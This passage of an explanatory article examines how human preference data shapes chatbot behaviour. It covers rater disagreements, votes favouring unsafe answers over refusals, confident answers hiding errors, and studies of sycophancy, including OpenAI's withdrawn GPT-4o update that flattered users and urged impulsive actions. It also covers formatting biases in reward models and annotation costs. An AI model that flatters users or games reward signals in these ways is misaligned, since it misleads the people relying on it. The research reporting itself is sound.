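The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets both asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 models, so they vary in tone and in whether the model engages with the topic at all. Community Alignment took four answers from a single model instructed to express diverse values, so they vary in content but are fairly consistent in style. A developer who wants to know how cautious a chatbot should be would learn more from PRISM, and could find this out before paying for any votes.

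### What different groups reward

| Dataset | Who chose | Trait of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Visitors to a public website | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's annotators | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's annotators | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
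| PRISM | Participants discussing contentious topics | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Participants discussing contentious topics | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Reddit users | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Reddit | Reddit users | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

When Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, they found that one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other often supplied unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe one, so the result isn't mainly about chatbots that refuse innocent requests. Anthropic's annotators tended to prefer the refusal, but they didn't favour caution in general, since they also marked down answers that expressed uncertainty.

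LMArena's visitors had no guidelines, and some were probably testing what a chatbot would agree to do. Anthropic asked its annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness. The same person might well vote differently in the two settings, so we can't conclude from their choices that the visitors are more reckless people than the annotators.

The groups also disagreed about informality. LMArena's voters and Reddit's users strongly favoured an informal tone, whereas PRISM's participants disliked it more than any other trait the researchers compared across datasets.

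Developers often mix such datasets, and a standard reward model has no explicit way to represent the disagreement. Suppose jokes win 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 40% in another. In an equal mix they win half the time, and the reward model learns that jokes make no difference, which is true of neither group. If the first dataset is three times as large as the second, jokes win 55% of the time. By the formula in the previous section, with a KL weight of 0.1, even this mild preference would take a chatbot from joking in half its answers to joking in 88% of them. A real reward model might do better by using differences between the datasets' prompts, but a developer can't rely on that.

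All the figures in the table are correlations, because a vote doesn't record which of the many differences between two answers decided it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) points out that people naturally discount irrelevant differences when they explain someone's choice, whereas the usual preference model treats every difference as an equally plausible reason.

In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic everywhere, including for users who ask about it, because it can learn a trait that correlates with people's choices without causing them.

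The evidence that the votes affect the reward model is stronger. The researchers took up to 1,000 LMArena comparisons in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the winner and loser in each, and trained a reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%. Its scores on other abilities, such as mathematics and following instructions, didn't change significantly. A small number of votes can evidently determine much of what a reward model learns about refusals.

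### How confidence hides errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested the effect of confidence by giving several chatbots a hidden instruction to respond either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Annotators hired through Prolific marked factual errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a sample of the answers themselves.

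| Tone | Annotators found a factual error in | Researchers found one in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found that assertive answers were wrong most often, yet annotators found the fewest errors in them. The sample was small, and the percentages fit 14 faulty answers out of 57 assertive ones and 6 out of 48 cautious ones, so assertive answers may not be twice as likely to be wrong. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims. But annotators found errors in only 2.2% of assertive answers, while the researchers found them in 24.6%. That difference is too large to blame on the sample size, so annotators missed most of the errors in assertive answers.

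Separate groups of annotators rated the answers' assertiveness and overall quality, and the two ratings were strongly correlated (0.68). Either assertiveness makes an answer seem better, or good answers come across as assertive. In a related experiment, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating more than any other fault, and much more than factual errors did. Training on ratings like these would discourage refusals more strongly than mistakes.

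The study has much weaker evidence on whether RLHF itself makes chatbots sound more confident. Its evidence is that people rated Meta's Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, as more assertive than Cohere's Command at the same level of quality. These models differ in many other ways, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere. Llama 2 also wasn't always confident. When asked how to make sloe gin with no instruction about tone, it warned that this might be illegal and gave no recipe. When instructed to be assertive, it praised the drink and began listing ingredients.

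Later results suggest that people do reward confidence, but that this depends on the subject. In the HUMAINE study, Prolific found that answers with better-calibrated confidence did slightly worse. The odds ratio was 0.91 for each standard deviation of better calibration, which would lower an even chance of winning to 48%. Reddit users also favoured definitive answers. PRISM's participants, however, disliked definite opinions on topics such as religion and abortion, though they disliked a refusal to engage even more. People may want certainty about how to fix a boiler but balance about abortion, so a reward model that gave higher scores to certainty on every subject would score answers about abortion wrongly.

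### Agreement in preference data

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early study of flattery. It tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all five adjusted their answers to please the user. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and repeated users' mistakes about who had written a poem. When a user challenged a correct answer by asking "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

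The researchers tested whether human feedback was responsible by having GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 traits, then using the traits to predict which answer annotators had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single trait changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and annotators also favoured truthful answers.

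In a second test, a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favoured the agreeing answers, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 drafts using another reward model, while the bare corrections explained nothing. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answers, although the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. People also mostly preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

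These people didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and had no internet access, so the test measured how well they could tell a good argument from a bad one, not how much they enjoyed being told they were right.

Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but two kinds decreased when the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of several answers. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences were one cause among several, a more careful claim than the common summary that annotators taught chatbots to flatter.

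A weakness of such work is that agreeing with a user is often correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, took this into account. The study used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to score how far each answer agreed with it. About 92% of the model's verdicts on test items matched people's.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap |
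|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Annotators preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and the gap was often largest when the user was right. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where the gap was 23.4 points when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users of the site, so many were presumably judging replies to their own moral claims. People are likely to be less objective about their own claims than about a stranger's.

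Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on these datasets, so they can't say how much sycophancy a given gap would produce. They did find that putting a one-paragraph description of the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested, by 7 points on average. A developer could therefore remove every flattering vote from its data and still increase sycophancy by giving the chatbot a memory of its users.

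### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

The most famous case of sycophancy occurred in a product used by hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about a day.

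Besides the new reward for users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the update included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback for making the model "overly supportive but disingenuous".

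Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the company's formal tests tracked sycophancy. The results of those tests looked good, as did those of an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the users' response despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

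The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy. OpenAI's A/B tests measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal it had just added to training. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not it has improved. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behavioural problems, even when the A/B results look good.

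OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and it doesn't mention in its accounts having tested it by retraining the model without the ratings. The ratings are a plausible cause, but outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from them rather than from other parts of the update. OpenAI also chose how heavily to weight the ratings, so users' preferences alone didn't determine the result.

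### Two estimates of the reward for flattery

HUMAINE directly estimates how much flattery helps an answer win. Prolific had a language model score the conversations for sycophancy, then calculated how the odds of winning changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in that score. Pooling all the votes gave an odds ratio of 1.33, which raises an even chance of winning to 57%. After adjusting for each model's overall strength, it fell to 1.12, which raises an even chance to 53%.

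An invented example shows how the two can differ. Suppose model S beats model W 60% of the time because it gives better advice, and S is also the more flattering of the two in 80% of their contests. Flattery has no effect on the voters. The more flattering answer still wins 56% of the time (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%), because it usually comes from the better model. Pooling the votes therefore makes flattery look rewarded, but the apparent reward disappears if we compare the contests in which S flattered more with those in which it flattered less, since S wins 60% of both.

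Prolific attributes about 60% of the pooled effect to differences between models, and says the cause is weak models that happen to be sycophantic. But if weak models flattered more, flattering answers would normally lose more often, making the pooled figure too low. For the figure to be too high, stronger models must have been somewhat more flattering on balance, which is hard to reconcile with Prolific's statement that models relying on flattery are near the bottom of its ranking. Prolific doesn't release the conversations, so outsiders can't easily resolve this.

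The lower estimate may be wrong too. If a model wins partly because it flatters, those wins raise its estimated general strength, so adjusting for strength removes some of the real effect of flattery.

### Is it the crowd or the pooling?

One view is that crowds cause sycophancy because people like hearing that they are right, so any chatbot trained on their votes will learn to tell them so. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) supports part of this view. It describes research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased, and people can't be expected to vote against flattery they don't notice.

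Prolific argues that people generally prefer effective answers to flattering ones, and that the danger lies in pooling their votes. In HUMAINE, more effective answers that were neither longer nor more flattering won about 2.5 times as often as less effective answers that were wordier or more flattering. Within models, effectiveness also had a larger effect than flattery, with an odds ratio of 1.28. On this view, a developer who trains on the pooled votes rewards flattery more than twice as strongly as people do.

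The difference matters because training amplifies it. Suppose a chatbot starts out giving the more flattering of two answers half the time, and is trained with a KL weight of 0.1 on a reward model that has learned the odds ratio exactly. It would end up giving that answer 76% of the time with the lower odds ratio and 95% with the higher one. Pooling could therefore make the problem considerably worse, though the chatbot would become much more flattering even with the lower ratio.

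Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia reach a similar conclusion mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). To a first approximation, training makes a model agree with users more whenever answers that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than answers that don't. Such gaps in reward were common in their simulations.

Prolific's argument is also missing a step, because Prolific didn't train a reward model on its votes. A reward model is given the whole answer and may learn to credit good advice separately from praise, in which case its scores wouldn't simply reproduce the pooled figure. Community Alignment took all its answers from one model and showed the smallest preference for agreement, which gives Prolific some indirect support. But its annotators, topics and instructions also differed from those of the other datasets, and any of these could explain the smaller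 preference.

More careful pooling can't remove a bias that all raters share, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that shared working conditions can create one. Raters therefore seem to supply a small bias, which pooling and training can make large. The Chatbot Arena votes on invalid moral claims also suggest that the raters, and not only the pooling, are responsible.

Developers can evidently resist the bias. Prolific found almost no link between how new a model was and how much it flattered, and one company's flagship went from among the most sycophantic models in the study to roughly neutral in a single generation. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop agreement from increasing. But users are often right, and unless the penalty applies only to agreement with mistaken claims, it will also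 discourage the chatbot from confirming true ones.

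## Formatting and favourite words

A chatbot can give the boiling times for an egg in one sentence, or it can list them in bullet points under a heading, with the words "runny yolk" in bold and an egg emoji at the end. The content is the same, but the second version looks more organised, and an annotator in a hurry can see at a glance that it covers the question. Chatbots usually produce such formatting in Markdown, a plain-text notation in which, for example, two asterisks on each side of a phrase make it bold.

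Movva and colleagues found that, with length held constant, answers with Markdown formatting had a win rate 19 points higher on LMArena. In an otherwise even contest, the more heavily formatted answer would win about 60% of the time. Formatting may not have caused all of these wins, since the models that format most could also give the best answers. Formatting can also make an answer easier to follow, as a list does in a recipe.

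### The same answer with and without formatting

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of formatting separately from content in *From Lists to Emojis*, a paper from that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They took answers with a certain kind of formatting, made copies without it, and had GPT-4 and several reward models choose between the two versions, using 200 pairs for each kind of formatting. An unbiased judge would choose each version half the time. The researchers also counted how often formatting appeared in the winning and losing answers from about 50,000 human votes on Chatbot Arena.

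| Formatting | Human votes: winners that had it | Human votes: losers that had it | GPT-4 chose the formatted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 7.6% | 4.5% | 89.5% |
| Lists | 38.8% | 31.7% | 75.8% |
| Emojis | 0.7% | 0.6% | 86.8% |

The responses people preferred had more bold text and lists, but they were also longer (192 words on average, against 160), which could explain part of the difference. The difference for emojis is too small to show that people like them. GPT-4's preferences are far stronger, and content can't explain them because it was the same in both copies.

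Reward models varied a lot. One chose the bold copy 95.5% of the time but the copy with emojis only 15% of the time. The result for emojis therefore depends heavily on the judge, and a chatbot trained on GPT-4's choices could learn to use emojis often even though human voters did not favour them.

### How a few hundred pairs bias a reward model

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much biased data it takes to make a reward model favour formatting. They removed every pair containing the formatting being tested from a public set of comparisons labelled by GPT-4, then added a small number of pairs in which the two answers differed only in formatting and the formatted one always won.

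| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Reward model prefers bold | Reward model prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500. But the experiment made the bias unusually easy to learn, because the added pairs all favoured the formatted answer and the remaining data had no formatted answers that could contradict them. Real annotators are less consistent, so it would probably take more of their votes to have the same effect.

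Real datasets also contain far more formatted answers. When the researchers trained a reward model on the full set of comparisons, with no planted bias, it scored the bold copy higher 89% of the time and the copy with a list higher 92.5% of the time.

Later training exploits such preferences because adding bullet points is much easier than improving an explanation. The researchers had a Llama 3 chatbot write five answers to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best and the worst, and trained the chatbot on these pairs with direct preference optimization. The chatbot already used a lot of bold text and lists, and training increased both, even with the reward model whose training data had contained no such formatting.

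Training in several rounds made the problem worse. When the starting model used less formatting, one round on 20,000 prompts increased formatting about as much as a single pass over all 60,000, and further rounds increased it beyond that. In each round the reward model scores the chatbot's newest answers, so formatting that scored well in one round appears in more answers in the next.

Removing all formatted answers from the data is a poor remedy. It discarded 57% of the researchers' pairs, and the reward model got worse at recognising good answers. Using a separate output for the unwanted trait, as in ODIN, worked better. Bold text is so rare that many batches of training data contain none. Its correlation with the score is meaningless in those batches, so the researchers skipped that part of the calculation for them. The preference for bold fell to 50.5% and for lists to 53%, with almost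 no loss of accuracy.

### How leaderboards correct for style

If formatting wins votes, a developer can climb a leaderboard without improving its chatbot's answers. LMArena's response, which it introduced in 2024 and calls style control, is to include style in the statistical model behind the ranking. The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley–Terry formula from the first section, with one strength $\theta$ for each chatbot. Style control adds a term:

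$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma \cdot d\big).$$

Here $d$ lists the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. $\gamma$ is the effect of each difference, estimated from all the votes together. The corrected ranking uses only $\theta$, which roughly measures how well a chatbot would do if its answers and its rivals' had the same style.

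For example, suppose two chatbots are equally good, but one wins 60% of their contests because it formats heavily. The ordinary ranking would put it about 70 points ahead on LMArena's scale. With style control, $\gamma$ would account for the lead and the two would tie. AlpacaEval, a leaderboard with an automatic judge, makes a similar correction, but only for length.

The correction counts a list as style even when it makes a recipe easier to follow, so the chatbot gets no credit for it. The estimate of $\gamma$ can also partly reflect real quality if answers with more formatting tend to be better in ways the formula doesn't measure. Traits that aren't in $d$, such as a flattering tone, still raise a chatbot's score.

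Zhang and colleagues ranked eight models with a reward model before and after correcting it for bold text and lists. After the correction, Llama 3 70B fell from second place to fifth, while a system built on GPT-4 Turbo rose from seventh to third. The reward model was itself built on Llama, so it may have favoured other Llama models in both rankings.

### Where "delve" came from

Chatbots also overuse certain words. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words that had suddenly become common in biomedical abstracts and that ChatGPT used more than scientists did. "Delves" rose from 0.2 uses per million words in 2020 to 14 in 2024. Abstracts that GPT-3.5 wrote for the study used it 183 times per million words.

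The journalist Alex Hern popularised one explanation in a Guardian newsletter in April 2024, republished as AOL's *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*. The argument needs four premises:

1. People in Nigeria use "delve" more than people in Britain and the United States.
2. Enough of them worked on ChatGPT to influence it.
3. They wrote answers containing the word, or preferred answers that contained it.
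4. Training turned their habit into ChatGPT's.

**Do Nigerians use "delve" more?** Hern's article gives no figures. Juzek and Ward found no variety of English in which the overused words were especially common, but they had only about a million words for most varieties, in which "delve" might appear once or twice. In *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, Ugwuanyi (2026) checked a much larger collection of online news and found that "delve into" was most common in several Asian countries, including Malaysia and India. Nigeria and Ghana were not at the top. This undermines the idea that the word is distinctively African, but Nigerians could still use it more than Americans do. Hern's claim was also about business English, not news.

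The best figure in favour comes from *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026), where "delve" was about four times as common in a Nigerian corpus as in an American one. However, the Nigerian figure rests on five pairs of adjacent words that included "delve". Each use normally appears in two such pairs, so there may have been only three uses.

The weakness of this evidence matters outside AI research. After the investor Paul Graham wrote that "delve" in an email was a sign of ChatGPT, many Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school. Ugwuanyi argues that the story encourages people to treat ordinary African English as suspect.

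**Did Nigerians train ChatGPT?** Companies hired annotators in Africa, but OpenAI hasn't published the nationalities of ChatGPT's annotators. The worker in Hern's article was a content moderator in Kenya. The InstructGPT annotators who gave a nationality were mostly Filipino, Bangladeshi or American.

Juzek and Ward have tested twice whether annotators prefer the overused words. In the first experiment, 201 people in India compared abstracts with and without them and showed no significant preference overall. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, people tended to choose the other abstract, perhaps because they already associated the word with ChatGPT. The researchers had also forced ChatGPT to include particular words, which could make an abstract worse.

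The second experiment, by Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, avoided that problem:

1. The researchers had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue almost 10,000 biomedical abstracts. One was the base model, which had only gone through pretraining, and the other was the tuned model. They noted which words the tuned model used more.
2. The tuned model wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. Each version got a score that rose with the number of these words in it, and words with a larger increase counted for more.
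3. The researchers discarded versions that contained "delve" or any of the other 20 notorious words, because readers might recognise them.
4. They chose 30 pairs of similar length, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring version of the same abstract.
5. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, 90% of them in Africa, to say which version they preferred.

The researchers excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 ratings. People chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

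The effect is small and less certain than the paper suggests. The main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20. The researchers also ran a regression that allows for this, but the high significance they report comes from comparing the result with 0% instead of the relevant 50%. The regression implies a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the true preference could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 55%.

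Even a firm result wouldn't show that African English was responsible. Juzek and Ward had no comparison group from Britain or the United States, and they didn't directly test "delve", since they had removed it. They suggest another possible cause: people who skim unfamiliar text treat certain words as a sign of quality. In that case, annotators in Ohio might make the same choices as annotators in Lagos.

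The premise that training spread the words has the most support. In the comparison of the two Llama models, "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51 uses per million words and the verb "underscore" from 4 to 125. The exact multiples are unreliable, since 0.6 per million in a text of about two million words is roughly one use. But of 32 words that other researchers had described as typical of chatbots, 28 were more common in the tuned model.

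A slight preference could be enough to cause this. A reward model that has learned a 52.4% preference multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by about 2.6 with a KL weight of 0.1, and by more than 100 with InstructGPT's weight of 0.02, according to the formula in the section on length. But the tuned Llama had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the words could have come from demonstrations instead of comparisons.

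Chooi tried to test whether annotators' English influences the models they help to train. Scale AI closed its Remotasks platform in Nigeria between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, so Nigerians could have helped to train the first model but probably not the second. The two base models were about equally close to Nigerian English in their use of word pairs. Tuning moved Llama 2 closer to it and Llama 3.1 further away. Llama 2 also avoided contractions such as "it's", as formal Nigerian writing does.

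That fits the hypothesis, but it is not known whether Meta used Nigerian annotators at all. Chooi infers that it did from Scale AI's position in the market. The Nigerian corpus was also entirely written text, so Llama 2 may simply have become more formal. "Delve" was more common in the output of the tuned Llama 3.1, which supposedly had no Nigerian annotators. That output contained 12 word pairs with "delve", compared with 7 in a slightly smaller sample from the tuned Llama 2.

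Favourite words also change quickly between models. Juzek and Ward found that "delves" fell from 183 uses per million words in abstracts written by GPT-3.5 to 23 in those written by the later GPT-4o mini, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. Annotators' dialects are unlikely to have changed that much between the two models, though OpenAI may have hired different people or deliberately corrected for "delve". Post-training probably does increase the use of these words, but the link to Nigerian English is unproven.

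### The em dash

*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) offers a different kind of explanation for chatbots' use of the em dash, the long dash that many readers now take as a sign of AI writing. The paper traces it to pretraining on web pages written in Markdown, where rows of dashes separate sections and single dashes mark list items. A model might learn from this that dashes mark boundaries. If a user then asks for plain prose, headings and bullets disappear, but the em dash can stay because it is also ordinary punctuation.

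Freeburg had 12 models write essays on everyday topics, then repeated the task with an instruction to avoid Markdown. Four of the models were also given a third version of the task, which explicitly banned em dashes.

| Model | Em dashes per 1,000 words | Told to avoid Markdown | Also told to avoid em dashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.5 | 8.2 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
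| GPT-5.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2, but individual essays ranged from 0.3 to 17, so a high rate alone doesn't show that a machine wrote the text. Meta's Llama models used none.

These measurements show that models differ greatly and that some keep using em dashes even when told not to. They only partly support the Markdown theory, which predicts that em dashes will remain when a model is told to avoid Markdown. Of the eight models that used more than three em dashes per 1,000 words in the main experiment, four used at least 80% fewer after that instruction.

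The paper's account of annotators is conjecture. Freeburg proposes that evaluators are disproportionately technical people who find prose with em dashes precise and articulate, and so reward it. The study included no evaluators and examined no preference data. Its only comparison of a base model with its tuned version counts against the explanation for that model. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced four em dashes in about 8,200 words, well below the human average, and the tuned version produced none.

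Freeburg answers that some companies' training amplifies the tendency and other companies' training suppresses it. That may be true, but it fits any result, and Freeburg acknowledges that the theory is hard to falsify. The paper also discusses the rival explanations that models may have learned to use em dashes from nineteenth-century books, or that evaluators may associate them with educated writing.

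### Telling an annotator's habit from a pretraining habit

A first test for the source of a favourite word is to give a base model and its tuned version the same texts to continue. If both overuse the word compared with human writers, the habit probably comes from pretraining, and if only the tuned version does, it comes from post-training. Older base models are safer for this test because recent ones are trained on web text that includes a lot of chatbot writing, so a habit that began with an earlier model's annotators could now appear in pretraining.

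The next step is to find the stage at which the habit appears, which requires versions of the model saved after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training. A jump in the word's frequency after fine-tuning suggests that the habit came from the demonstrations, while a jump after preference training suggests the comparisons or the reward model. Researchers can then search the demonstrations for the word and check whether answers containing it won comparisons more often.

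OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creatures, and found that the reward meant to encourage that personality scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. The habit then spread to answers given without the personality, and OpenAI found many examples in the supervised fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5.

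An outsider who couldn't see that reward could easily have attributed the habit to annotators who liked fantasy novels. Even a habit that clearly comes from post-training may be unrelated to how annotators speak.

To show that annotators' English leads chatbots to favour "delve", researchers would need to vary the annotators. They could show the same pairs of responses, differing only in that word, to people in Nigeria, India and the United States, and give some people in each group less time. Chooi proposes going further and training identical base models, with identical demonstrations, on feedback from different English-speaking communities. If only the model trained on Nigerians' choices began to favour "delve", their English would be the best explanation, but if all the models did, the cause would more likely be the task or the training method.

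## What annotation costs

How much would an experiment like that cost? Articles about the annotation industry often mix up four amounts:

- *Pay* is what the annotator receives.
- *The bill* is what the data vendor charges the developer. It covers the annotator's pay, recruitment, management, software and the vendor's profit.
- *The cost per usable label* is what the developer spends on a batch of judgements, divided by the number it can use after quality checks.
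- *Total human-data spending* is everything a developer pays for human work in a year. This can include chatbot comparisons, but also, for example, a lawyer who writes test cases for a contract-reading program.

When an annotator earns $8 for a comparison, the vendor may bill the developer $13, and quality checks may bring the developer's cost to $22. Total spending is much harder to estimate because no large developer publishes it.

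### A budget for WebGPT's comparisons

WebGPT is a good basis for an estimate because Nakano and colleagues reported that each comparison took about 10 minutes and each demonstration about 15. OpenAI publicly released about 19,600 of the project's comparisons, which took about 3,270 hours at 10 minutes each.

Suppose the annotators earned $50 an hour and received 65% of what the vendor billed. Both numbers are assumptions, though the 65% share is close to recent figures for one large vendor.

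| | Per comparison | All 19,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' pay | $8.33 | $163,000 |
| Vendor's share | $4.49 | $88,000 |
| Developer's bill | $12.82 | $251,000 |

A demonstration takes 50% longer, so the annotator would be paid $12.50 and the client would be billed $19.23. WebGPT's 6,209 demonstrations would add about $119,000 to the bill.

The cost rises in proportion to the hourly rate and to the number of people who judge each pair of answers. The next table varies both and keeps the 10 minutes and the 65% fixed. Its highest rate comes from Sacra's *Mercor*, an investor-research profile of the data vendor, which puts the average earnings of Mercor's experts above $85 an hour.

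| Hourly pay | One annotator per pair | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $25,000 | $75,000 | $126,000 |
| $15 | $75,000 | $226,000 | $377,000 |
| $50 | $251,000 | $754,000 | $1,256,000 |
| $85 | $427,000 | $1,282,000 | $2,136,000 |

The same 19,600 comparisons can therefore cost $25,000 or $2.1 million. A quoted price means little without the hourly rate, the time per comparison and the number of annotators.

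Extra annotators help most when disagreement comes from random mistakes. If each person picks the better answer 84% of the time, a majority of three picks it 93% of the time. At $50 an hour, the two extra annotators would cost a developer $503,000. The developer could instead spend that money on two new comparisons for each original one, with one person judging each, and accept more errors.

### From the bill to a usable comparison

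Developers don't train on every comparison they pay for. A rough formula for the cost of those they do use is

$$\text{cost per usable label} = \frac{\text{hourly pay} \times \text{hours per judgement} \times \text{judgements per pair}}{\text{annotators' share of the bill} \times \text{share of pairs used}}.$$

Nakano and colleagues trained their final reward models on about 16,000 comparisons and kept the other 5,500, about a quarter, for evaluation. If a developer holds out the same share of the 19,600 comparisons, the cost per training comparison rises from $12.82 to about $17. The developer needs the held-out comparisons to test whether the reward model works.

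Calibration adds to the cost. WebGPT's researchers used about 100 comparisons to check agreement. If all 56 annotators completed them, the project paid for about 5,600 judgements of the same 100 pairs. At the assumed rates, these would cost about $72,000 and raise the price of each training comparison to about $22. This is an upper estimate for calibration, because some annotators may have written only demonstrations. It leaves out the researchers' time and the paid trial of a few hours that each applicant completed.

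Annotators also spent much of their paid time producing information that the researchers didn't train on. In the full procedure, annotators rated the trustworthiness of references, marked how well each claim was supported, and compared the answers on several qualities before giving a final verdict. Most of these steps were compulsory only 10% of the time. The researchers trained only on the final verdict, and merged "much better" with "better". When they tried to train the reward model on some of the other information, its accuracy didn't improve significantly.

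Nakano and colleagues designed the procedure to make the verdicts less noisy. If a developer skipped those steps to pay for one minute instead of ten, annotators who hadn't checked the references might give different verdicts. But nobody knows how much of the ten minutes was necessary, and because the bill rises in proportion to time, this matters as much as the hourly rate.

The price per label also depends on what counts as a label. One InstructGPT ranking could yield 36 comparisons, so each comparison would cost far less than the ranking, but comparisons from the same ranking were not independent.

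In WebGPT's experiments, each doubling of the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. Going from 16,000 to 32,000 comparisons would add $205,000 to the bill, the next doubling $410,000, and the one after that $820,000, each for the same 1.8 points if the trend continued. Despite these steeply diminishing returns, buying more human judgements was much more effective at that scale than training a bigger reward model on the same ones, since doubling the model's size raised accuracy by only about 0.4 points.

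### What vendors earned in 2026

Mercor, founded in 2023 as a recruitment tool, is one of the fastest-growing data vendors. Its co-chief executive, Brendan Foody, said that annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*). Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so the figure implies that Mercor billed about $167 million that month. It does not show that Mercor earned $2 billion in a year. The $20 billion in the headline is what investors think the company is worth.

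Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents cited in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Mercor's top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

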